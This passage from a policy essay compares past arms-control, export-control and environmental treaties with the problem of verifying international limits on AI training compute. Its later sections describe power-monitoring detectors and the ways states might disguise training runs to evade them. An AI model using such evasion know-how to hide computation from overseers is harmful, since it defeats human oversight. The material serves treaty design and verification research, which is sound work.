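The United States also wanted to protect its biodefence programme, the largest that any country in the talks had described. Mahley said that declarations broad enough to cover all such work would create a "truly unbearable" risk to national security information. That September, press reports revealed that, to study the threat, American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could have made germ agents. The reports show that Washington had military secrets of the kind it said it was protecting. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2001) argued that other countries would generally have found such biodefence work reassuring if the United States had routinely declared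 it, but that leaks could encourage them to start dangerous projects of their own.

In the dispute over export controls, the United States put security ahead of sales. Some delegations wanted the protocol's parties to abolish separate arrangements such as the Australia Group, through which exporting countries coordinate their controls on materials and equipment useful for chemical and biological weapons. Mahley refused to give up these controls, although American firms might have sold more abroad without them. One delegation also wanted to remove the references to confidential business information, which it said concerned only a few advanced countries.

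Daley lists commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls as causes of the protocol's failure, without ranking them. Comparing the United States with its allies helps separate these causes. The European Union supported the text, although members such as Britain and Germany had large drug companies. The United States differed more clearly in the scale of its biodefence work. It also had the world's largest biotechnology industry, so the comparison does not rule out a commercial motive. But biodefence and doubts about verification would probably have been enough on their own for Washington to refuse the protocol.

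*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson et al., 2001) disputed those doubts, calling the American assessments illogical. If that is right, the technical argument may have been partly a cover for biodefence or commercial interests. The protocol might have failed even without the American rejection, because some governments were holding out for an end to export controls.

### Selling drones under a missile agreement

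Commercial advantage influenced the rules for exporting large drones more directly. In 1987 the United States and six other countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Its aim was later extended to missiles that could deliver chemical and biological weapons. The MTCR, which now has 35 members, is a voluntary arrangement rather than a treaty, and it restricts exports but not possession. Under its guidelines, members should almost always refuse to export a missile or drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km.

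Countries that observe an export limit lose income from the sales they refuse, and the buyers can still buy from a seller outside the arrangement. China has never joined the MTCR, although it agreed in 1992 to follow its guidelines. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) cites reports that China has exported drones in the MTCR's most restricted category.

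From 2017 the United States asked its partners to relax the MTCR guidelines for some drones. In July 2020 it announced, without waiting for them, that it would treat large drones slower than 800 km/h as belonging to a less restricted category. The propeller-driven MQ-9 Reaper flies well below that speed. President Biden kept the policy, and in January 2025 his administration allowed more flexibility in reviewing exports, according to Wilson and Swope (2025), in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*. On 15 September 2025 the State Department said it would review drone exports in much the same way as exports of fighter aircraft, which the MTCR does not cover because they carry a pilot. None of these steps required other members to agree to a new text.

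Officials were open about the commercial motive. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the State Department told Congress the change would open new markets. An unnamed official said it would make the United States "the premier drone provider" instead of leaving that position to Turkey and China. According to Reuters (2025), the new reading could allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers that Saudi Arabia has requested, possibly as part of a $142 billion arms deal.

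Supporters also made a strategic case. The Washington Institute (2025) argued that American restraint had let China and Turkey gain influence as well as sales. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* went further and described the selective spread of American drones and missiles as part of the solution to current security problems. Exporting a drone can earn money for its manufacturer and strengthen an ally, so commercial and strategic motives both favoured the sale.

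Ukraine is a more revealing case because sales and security conflicted there. According to Kuramitsu, in September 2025 the United States was not selling or donating large drones to Ukraine because it feared the technology would fall into enemy hands. This suggests that security could still override sales, although Ukraine might not have been able to afford many Reaper drones.

The security argument for restricting slow drones had also weakened. Experts had worried for at least 25 years that a hostile government might convert drones into cruise missiles, but RAND studies in 2014 and 2018 played down the danger. The American proposals of 2018 kept the restrictions on cruise missiles and complete drone factories. Profit and competition probably decided the outcome for drones, but American officials no longer valued that restriction much. The former State Department official Vann Van Diepen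 warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could make it easier to justify relaxing them later for missiles with conventional warheads.

It is less clear that the restriction caused American companies to lose the market. Turkey's widely exported TB2 drone carries about 150 kg, well below the 500 kg threshold, so American firms could have sold something similar without facing the strong presumption of refusal. Udinmwen (2026), in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia*, reports SIPRI figures that attribute 86% of military drone exports to the United States and Iran. Those exports mostly supplied the two sides in one war, so they are weak evidence about competition for buyers of Reapers.

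The United States also loosened its rules for smaller drones. Since 13 August 2026, companies have been able to export most commercial drones that fly for less than three hours to most countries without a licence, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) explains. The previous threshold was 30 minutes. On the same day, President Trump imposed tariffs on some imported drones and components, which protects American manufacturers at home. The Commerce Department kept its missile-technology controls on drones with a range of at least 300 km.

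China announced similar changes that October. It tightened controls on some higher-risk drone equipment and simplified exports of products that had become common in civilian life, according to Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026).

Both governments have in effect exempted drones with large civilian markets, and these exemptions have the weakness that the worked example suggests. The American rules still restrict sales to military users in some countries, but a small commercial drone can change hands after it leaves the factory, and soldiers in Ukraine have shown how easily it can carry a grenade.

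## How have limits on profitable technologies been reached?

The exemptions for commercial drones loosened existing limits as the civilian market grew. Governments have also accepted new restrictions on profitable industries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 opened civilian nuclear plants to international inspectors, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 did the same for chemical plants. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, an environmental treaty, restricted and eventually ended most production of chemicals that companies were selling worldwide.

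### Nuclear energy in exchange for inspections

Under the NPT, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, and all other parties promise never to acquire any. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to share equipment and knowledge. Article III requires the states without weapons to accept safeguards on all their civilian nuclear material. Safeguards are the inspections and material accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts the material to a bomb. These safeguards must not hamper a country's economic or technological development.

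This is a carve-out like the one in the worked example, because countries can still earn money from reactors. They can also enrich uranium and extract plutonium from used fuel (reprocessing), although either process can produce material for a bomb.

Article IV did not satisfy West Germany, whose companies hoped to export reactors. The treaty would open their plants to inspectors without requiring the same of their American competitors. In February 1967 the foreign minister, Willy Brandt, discussed industrial espionage with the American secretaries of state and defense, according to a chronology published by the National Security Archive. West German negotiators were still worried in 1969. In talking points included in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 14146 From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State*, they asked for support on freedom of research and called it vital that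 the United States keep its promise to accept safeguards on its own civilian plants.

President Johnson had made that promise in December 1967, and Britain made a similar one. Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that these offers were critical in easing fears of a commercial disadvantage. The offers made treatment more equal in principle than in practice, because the IAEA has inspected only a few of the American plants.

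Bonn's concerns were not only commercial. In the same talking points, it sought assurances about NATO and about the Soviet Union's claimed right to intervene in Germany. Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* describes how the finance minister, Franz Josef Strauß, passed on a warning that Moscow might use the treaty to push the country towards neutrality. West Germany signed only after an election had made Brandt chancellor. Wilson Center's *US Embassy Bonn Telegram 15293* (1969) records that Bonn made ratification conditional on the outcome of the safeguards talks, so the commercial terms probably influenced ratification more than signing.

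### Confining the inspectors to agreed points

In 1970 the IAEA set up a committee, open to all its members, to draft a standard safeguards agreement. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* credits many of the agreement's ideas to scientists at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in West Germany. They proposed that inspectors follow the flow of nuclear material by measuring it at certain "strategic points" in a plant, using instruments where possible.

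Inspectors can detect missing nuclear material by measuring what enters a plant, what leaves and what is in storage, without studying the valuable machinery in between. If a fuel plant starts the month with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find only 490 kg, 30 kg is missing. The method works less well in very large plants. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times what the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

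The West Europeans got routine inspections limited to strategic points agreed in advance. The United States, the Soviet Union and others insisted that inspectors make their own measurements instead of just checking a government's accounts. The IAEA could also seek a special inspection with wider access. The resulting model agreement, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, requires the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets".

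West Germany and its partners in EURATOM, the European nuclear community, wanted still more protection. They first proposed that EURATOM apply the safeguards while the IAEA made spot checks. In the end both organisations inspected, with EURATOM's inspectors spending more time at each plant. Japan demanded equal treatment and got similar terms. IAEA negotiators claimed that the reasons for these arrangements were purely technical. Fischer calls this claim a "convenient fiction", because West Germany and Japan would not have ratified the treaty without the arrangements. West Germany ratified it in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

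The focus on declared material made undeclared plants easier to hide. According to Baker, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under such agreements without the IAEA noticing. Iraq worked on its bomb at the same site as its declared reactors, behind a high earth bank. The negotiators had expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and governments to refuse wider access. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme, the IAEA developed an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more access, but each state has to accept it separately.

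The feared industrial espionage does not seem to have happened. An IAEA report that Baker quotes found no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970 and no complaint from any inspected government, although the agency has an obvious interest in saying so.

### Common rules for competing exporters

In May 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

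The NPT's export rule left sellers considerable freedom. Parties may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if safeguards cover the material. West Germany took this to mean that each exporting country would decide which equipment counted. France had not joined the treaty. A customer outside the treaty could put an imported reactor under safeguards while running its own plant without inspections.

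Nuclear exporters faced a version of the prisoner's dilemma, since any that insisted on strict conditions could lose the order to a less demanding rival. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil eight reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, while France was selling reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. That year the main suppliers began meeting in London to agree on common rules, which they published in 1978. The rules extended safeguards from sensitive equipment to the technology behind it. Brazil, for example, would have to declare any similar plant built there within 20 years, even one it built on its own. Fischer points out that this depends heavily on the buyer's honesty. Engineers can also apply what they learn in an inspected plant to a secret one, as reportedly happened in Brazil.

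American pressure stopped some of the sales. South Korea cancelled its order. France cancelled its sale to Pakistan and paid its own firms considerable compensation, but it had already handed over the blueprints. West Germany refused to cancel its contract with Brazil, but earned much less from it than hoped. The enrichment process proved uneconomic, and the first of the eight reactors did not start up until 2000.

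The suppliers took much longer to agree to demand safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear plants, an issue that the Wilson Center's *Briefing Paper, 'The Nuclear Suppliers Conference'* (1975) describes as central and divisive. They did so only after the Gulf War. In 2008 they exempted India, by then an important strategic partner of the United States and a promising market for reactors.

The United States also promoted enrichment and reprocessing centres that several countries would run together, so that staff from each country could watch the others. No government took up the idea. Pierre Huet, who had led joint European nuclear projects, said in the early 1970s that governments would share a project while it was far from making money, but would each want their own once they expected a profit soon. This suggests that joint ownership, the central idea of the Baruch Plan, becomes harder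 to arrange as a technology becomes more commercial.

### Why chemical companies supported a ban

In 1926, the American chemical industry helped keep the gas protocol from a Senate vote. By the late 1980s, trade associations in the United States, Europe and Japan supported a treaty banning chemical weapons. Their members had little military business to lose, and scandals were damaging the industry's reputation. Iraq had made its gas with Western chemicals and equipment, and a West German company had helped Libya build a weapons plant. Companies also preferred a single set of international rules to a growing number of national export controls. They opened plants for trial inspections during the talks, which let them object to unworkable procedures before the text was final.

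The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most relevant chemicals into three schedules according to their military and commercial uses.

| Schedule | Example | Commercial use | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost none | A country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, for research, medicine or protection against gas. |
| **2** | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks and of mustard gas | Moderate | Plants declare their production and accept inspections above set quantities. |
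| **3** | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | Large | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year and accept inspections above 200 tonnes. |

The lightest controls apply to the chemicals that earn the most money. This keeps costs down for companies, but inspectors rarely visit some plants that a government could misuse. For Schedule 3 plants and plants making other organic chemicals, the convention allows at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. If a country had 500 such plants, inspectors working at that limit would visit each one about once every 25 years on average. Chlorine is not on any schedule because countries need it for clean water and many ordinary products. Using it as a weapon is still illegal, but Syrian forces used it that way after Syria joined the convention in 2013, according to investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition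 of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that carries out the inspections.

A party that suspects a secret programme can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. But that government can insist on managed access, which lets it cover equipment, switch off computers and limit inspectors to rooms they choose at random, as long as it tries to show in other ways that the hidden items are lawful. Inspectors may wait up to 108 hours between arriving in the country and entering the disputed site. That gives companies time to put away their formulas and cheats time to remove evidence, although traces of chemical agents are hard to clean up completely.

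No party had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, 28 years after the convention entered into force, although the United States has publicly accused several parties of violations. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and might make a guilty government look innocent, and the accused could respond with a request of its own. After the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW for technical help identifying the poison instead of requesting an inspection in Russia. Without any challenge inspections, we don't know how well managed access would work against a government determined to hide something.

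Trade rules gave American companies a further reason to support the convention. Its parties may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with countries outside it, and since April 2000 the ban has also covered Schedule 2 chemicals. If the Senate had rejected the treaty, these bans would have applied to American firms' trade with its parties. The firms' trade association warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales. This was only about 1% of American chemical exports, but it gave supporters a business argument for sceptical senators. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it took effect, on condition that inspectors take no samples out of the country for analysis.

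### The Montreal Protocol and DuPont's change of position

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, disputed the evidence but promised to stop production if science showed a danger to health. It then helped organise an industry lobby against further regulation.

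In September 1986 the CFC industry's lobby accepted the idea of an international limit, and DuPont called for a worldwide cap. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze consumption of the main CFCs and required wealthier countries to halve it by the end of the 1990s. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Several facts count against the view that DuPont changed its position because it expected to profit from substitutes for CFCs. Substitutes cost several times as much to make as CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. A company with strong research could gain from such a restriction, and some Europeans suspected that American firms were ahead. But DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation began to seem less likely, and it had no full replacement ready to sell in 1987.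 It also opposed deep cuts in CFCs, which a company with a secret lead should have welcomed. Its British competitor ICI began large-scale production of the main substitute at about the same time as DuPont.

The threat of American regulation explains the change in 1986 better. Environmentalists had sued the government to make it restrict CFCs. A national law would not have bound DuPont's foreign competitors, but an international cap would have. European producers had more spare capacity, and their governments at first preferred a limit on capacity, which would have let those producers increase production.

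Scientific evidence is the best explanation for DuPont's decision in 1988 to stop producing CFCs. On 4 March its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify ending production. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and nine days later DuPont announced its withdrawal. The company's commercial prospects had hardly changed during those three weeks. However, the new treaty already required large cuts, and CFCs provided only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so acting on the evidence was fairly cheap.

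A production cap can also protect profits for a while, because scarcity raises prices. Suppose a company makes a chemical for $800 a tonne and sells 100 tonnes at $1,000 each, for a profit of $20,000. If a cap halves its sales but the price rises to $1,500, its profit rises to $35,000. The United States introduced a tax on CFCs in 1990, which took some of the gain from higher prices away from producers.

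### Poorer countries and outsiders

China and India had more to lose from the Montreal Protocol than their low CFC consumption implied, because they expected hundreds of millions of households to buy refrigerators. The 1987 text gave developing countries with low consumption an extra ten years to make the cuts, but both countries stayed out. In 1990 governments set up a fund to pay the additional cost of switching to substitutes. It started with $160 million for three years and would receive another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

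Staying out of the treaty also became expensive. From 1990 the parties stopped importing CFCs from countries outside it, and they later banned imports from those countries of refrigerators and other products containing CFCs. A country outside the treaty was exempt only if it showed that it met the treaty's limits anyway. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, but it is hard to say how much the fund and the trade measures each contributed, because they took effect at around the same time.

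The parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened its limits as substitutes became available. A two-thirds majority can speed up cuts to chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every party without another ratification. Wealthier countries ended almost all CFC production by 1996. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed to reduce those too.

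### Comparing the terms

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What stayed lawful** | Civilian nuclear energy, including enrichment and reprocessing | The civilian chemical industry | CFCs during the phase-out, then a few essential uses |
| **Who received compensation** | States without nuclear weapons, through a promise of access to civilian technology | Nobody in particular, although parties promised to keep chemical trade open | Developing countries, through the fund and extra time |
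| **What outsiders lost** | Much of their access to nuclear imports, after suppliers tightened their rules | Trade with parties in Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals | Trade with parties in CFCs and products containing them |
| **Whether a substitute existed** | Yes for electricity, but no equivalent for the bomb | Yes, since both superpowers had other weapons | Not fully in 1987, but companies developed several within a few years |

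None of these treaties required a country to close a profitable industry at once and without a replacement. All three restricted competing producers together, so a company that complied had less reason to fear losing customers to one that did not. They also made membership more valuable by limiting trade with outsiders, which works only if the parties control much of the market. A party can leave any of them, and the NPT requires only three months' notice and an explanation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed eight agreements or groups of agreements, including the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none specified conditions that would end the whole agreement.

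The two weapons treaties also set lighter rules for the parts of the industry that powerful producers cared about most. Uranium exporters, for example, won an exemption from inspections for uranium concentrate, the product they sold. Such concessions increased support for the treaties but left gaps in the checks.

All three cases are successes, so they can't show that these terms are enough to produce an agreement. The failed protocol to the biological weapons ban also had rules to protect trade secrets, but the United States rejected it.

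The Montreal Protocol is the weakest precedent for limiting a weapon. A country that secretly makes CFCs earns some money but cannot use them to threaten its neighbours, so the other parties lose little if they discover the violation late. They rely on each country's own reports, without routine inspections. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The six-year delay did limited damage to the ozone layer, but a hidden missile programme could change the balance of power in that time. American government estimates from 1988 also suggested that the benefits of cutting CFCs would far exceed the costs for the United States even if no other country cut them, so it did not face the prisoner's dilemma that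 makes arms control difficult.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent for limiting a technology that is valuable to both armies and companies. However, it required only countries without nuclear weapons to forgo them and allowed the five existing nuclear powers to keep building theirs. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide to inspecting a commercial industry, but the countries with the largest chemical arsenals had already decided to disarm.

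## Can a limit on AI compute be verified?

Inspectors can check a nuclear plant without studying all its machinery, because they can measure the uranium that enters and leaves. Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. AI chips are physical objects too, but a compute limit concerns how they are used. A chip that was just used to train a forbidden system looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions.

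### Compute on the two measures of dual use

AI compute has low distinguishability (how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use) and high integration (how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology). An army and a bank can buy the same chips from the same factory and install them in the same kind of building, and loading different software can switch the chips from civilian to military work. Daley notes that one cluster may also serve commercial products, research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector could therefore learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. This combination puts compute in the "dead zone" with cyber weapons and biotechnology. Four of the five episodes in that zone produced no agreement.

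A compute limit can avoid part of this problem by covering every large training run, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then have to tell large training runs from other work, but not military runs from civilian ones. The Baruch Plan took the same approach in 1946 when it proposed to outlaw all national enrichment plants. But such a limit also restricts companies with no interest in weapons.

A computing cluster's size is easier to observe than its purpose. Developers train the largest AI systems on many thousands of chips for months. If each chip draws about 1.1 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 100,000 chips need 110 megawatts, about as much as 90,000 American homes. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A state would therefore struggle to assemble a cluster of that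 size unnoticed. But 1,000 chips need only about one megawatt, which is ordinary for an industrial site. Compute may therefore fall outside the dead zone if the limit is high and instruments can recognise large training runs from outside the site.

### What a fixed limit allows

A limit can cap the total operations in a training run, in FLOP, or the speed at which chips work together, in FLOP per second, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains. Suppose a treaty caps each run at 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second is running at about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip. A thousand such chips would reach the cap in

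10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

The treaty would have to define an operation. Nvidia's older A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, according to figures in Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed cap permits more capable systems every year. If training becomes ten times as efficient, 10²³ FLOP will produce a system that used to take 10²⁴. The same 1,000 chips could then train it in about three days, or 100 chips could do so in 29 days. A developer who obeys the cap could build a system that would once have needed 10²⁵ FLOP.

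Estimates of the speed of these gains vary widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table shows the effect of those rates three years after a treaty.

| Compute needed halves every | Efficiency gain after three years | Chips needed to match the original 1,000-chip, 29-day run |
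|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 6 times | About 170 |
| 8 months | 23 times | About 44 |
| 5 months | 147 times | About 7 |

Researchers also disagree about who benefits. Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured gain appears only in large training runs. If they are right, the last column overstates what a small group could do, although developers just below a high cap would still benefit. Both estimates rely on methods developed by 2023, so the rate in 2026 could differ.

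Chips are also getting faster and more numerous. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues conclude that states probably cannot enforce a fixed compute limit indefinitely. They think states could instead use verification to oversee the most advanced systems for long enough to understand them and prepare defences. States could extend that period by restricting chip production or expensive experiments on new training methods, but at a high cost. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how states might check limits on research.

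Lowering the cap as efficiency improves would preserve its effect. But each reduction would bring smaller clusters under inspection, including those of universities and ordinary businesses, whereas the proposals that Baker and colleagues examine are designed for thousands of chips running for months.

### Six layers of verification

Under their scheme, operators would declare their large clusters and what they used them for. Inspectors would then have to establish that:

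- the operators really did the work they declared;
- that work obeyed the rules;
- the declared clusters did no other large-scale work;
- nobody had an undeclared large cluster.

A cheating state would choose the violation inspectors were least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch three kinds of violation 90% of the time but a fourth only 30%, the system would catch a cheating state only about 30% of the time. Before 1991, nuclear safeguards had this weakness because inspectors concentrated on declared plants.

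Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do all four jobs.

| Layer | What it observes | What else it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in the chips** | The code, data and models the chips use | Almost anything, unless encryption limits what leaves the chip | Some features exist, but they are probably not secure enough |
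| **Network taps** | Data that chips exchange | Models, training methods and users' data | Mostly designs, and the strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| **Analogue sensors** | Physical signals such as power use, checked against re-runs of some declared work | The timing and intensity of work, plus code and data if the re-runs are not secure | Early tests, mostly on single chips |
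| **Whistleblower programmes** | What employees choose to report | Secrets outside the agreed subject | Could start soon, but effectiveness is unclear |
| **Interviews with staff** | Employees' answers to agreed questions | Secrets that employees let slip | Could start soon, but effectiveness is unclear |
| **National intelligence** | Whatever agencies can discover | Anything, since no agreement limits it | In use already, but effectiveness is unclear |

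Security features in the chips could give the most precise information, but the inspected state may have designed the chips and would possess them. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own security technologies and a competitor's. Chip makers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The three layers that rely on people need little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With 30 people it would be 26%. Real employees would not act independently, because a government would pick people it trusted. Automation may also reduce the number of people a project needs.

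### What the 2026 tests found

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least developed. At that time, no published study had measured how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Several papers began to fill that gap in autumn 2026.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, other AI work and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had no earlier examples of. They then disguised training in four ways. The software detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time without earlier examples of them. It detected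 the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, or at least 98% after the researchers added a special rule. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheat would need more time or more chips.

That software learned partly from examples of disguised training, which inspectors might not have. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200, this method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

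At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings or wait for lasting patterns. The method also needs sound reference recordings, because it could miss hidden training if the reference were corrupted. The test used a very small model, and nobody knows whether the results would hold for a large one running on thousands of chips.

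Inspectors might prefer a single power meter for a whole data centre. When many chips train a system together, they alternate about once a second between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for finding this rhythm in simulated data. With two or more readings a second, the method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of those observations, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way.

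In small-scale training, that disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. On the 1,000 chips in the earlier example, a 29-day run would take 56 to 106 days if disguised. These results are promising, but they come from a model of a data centre, not a real one. Other work with a similar rhythm could also set off the alarm.

Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computing took place. In tests on A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that a power meter alone could miss hidden work equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity. In the theoretical worst case, it could miss more than the machine's entire declared capacity. The figure fell to 5.9% when inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions and impose other restrictions.

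These percentages are shares of peak capacity, which is about 10¹⁸ operations a second for the 1,000 chips in the example. If they applied to those chips, a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 28 days at 41% and about six and a half months at 5.9%. Inspectors using power meters could therefore check a rule against undeclared large training runs more easily than an exact FLOP total. They could check the total for a declared run by re-running samples of it, which requires access to the developer's code and data.

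### How fear of spying could defeat better monitoring

Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a certain size and accept monitoring of it. This would give each side warning of the other's progress without capping it. Daley assumes both governments want such an agreement, which is plausible only if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly.

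Even then, each state could limit access for fear of spying. Other states would then doubt its compliance and demand more access, which would renew the fear of spying.

Better analysis could make this cycle worse. Software that can find a forbidden training run in monitoring data can also find other things in it. Repeated reports on how busy the chips were might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images and hiring data, these reports might show when a new system was due. A government would also have to consider what its rival's future software could extract from stored data.

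In Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis raises both the chance of detecting cheating (τ) and what the inspecting state could gain from conflict after learning its rival's secrets (W_A). Better analysis makes a deal harder only if the second effect outweighs the first. Daley gives good reasons to think it could, but no measurements. The X-ray sensor developed for the 1987 missile treaty made a deal easier because it improved detection while revealing little about permitted missiles.

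### Separating compliance from the secrets around it

Daley proposes building monitoring systems with a property he calls filterability. Such a system would separate evidence of compliance from other information, and the inspected state could verify what it had collected, kept and passed on. Experts would test how much the system leaked, including when inspectors asked many questions and combined the answers. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and that nobody knows whether filterability would work against a hostile state.

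Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe one possible design. Taps would copy all the data entering and leaving a data centre, but inspectors would receive only hashes, short digital fingerprints that do not disclose the data. If inspectors questioned a record, the operator would send the original to a secure facility, which would check it against the fingerprint and the treaty's rules without showing it to the inspectors. The operator could check every outgoing fingerprint to make sure nothing else was leaving with it. The taps would not prevent forbidden work inside the building, but they would make it hard to send the results out secretly. The device is still a design, and its inventors estimate that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

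Inspectors of nuclear warheads have the same difficulty, since the measurements that can identify a warhead may also reveal secrets about its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports a working instrument that limits what it discloses without software or programmable parts. That should make it easier for both sides to check that the instrument has no hidden functions.

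Taking fewer readings may be a simple way to limit what power meters disclose. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that used physical signals from computers to recover the design of AI models and even users' text, so a fast probe could reveal far more than whether training is taking place. But their detector worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings, and the simulated data-centre meter needed only two readings a second. A slow meter might therefore detect training while revealing much less about the model, but researchers would have to test how much less.

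Daley also wants the two countries to test equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists from several countries spent two decades developing methods for monitoring nuclear tests that negotiators later used in the 1996 test-ban treaty. AI is changing too quickly for such a long programme, so he recommends short rounds of testing that researchers could begin unofficially. Inspectors also need quick results during monitoring, because if they discover a forbidden run only after the developer has finished and copied the system, they have evidence of a violation but can no longer stop it.

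### Ability gained after training

An AI system can gain abilities without another large training run, for example if developers let it do more computing before it answers a question. Daley therefore treats training compute as a warning sign and not as a measure of what a system can do. A limit on the number of chips used together could also cover this later computing, but it would restrict the services that developers sell, so companies would have more to lose from the treaty.

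### Work spread over many sites

Developers are also getting better at training one system across several smaller clusters. Ten sites with 100 chips each could complete the 10²⁴ FLOP run in the same 29 days if communication between them took no time. In practice the run would take longer, but a limit that applied separately to each building would still be inadequate. The limit would have to apply to all the compute used in a run, and the treaty would have to specify who was responsible if several companies or countries took part.

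Satellite images and visits to suspicious buildings become less useful as sites get smaller. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes would still work, as would recording where chips go after they leave the factory. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and 1,000 of them are missing. Inspectors who asked to see 3,000 registered chips, chosen at random, would have about a 95% chance of finding that at least one was missing.

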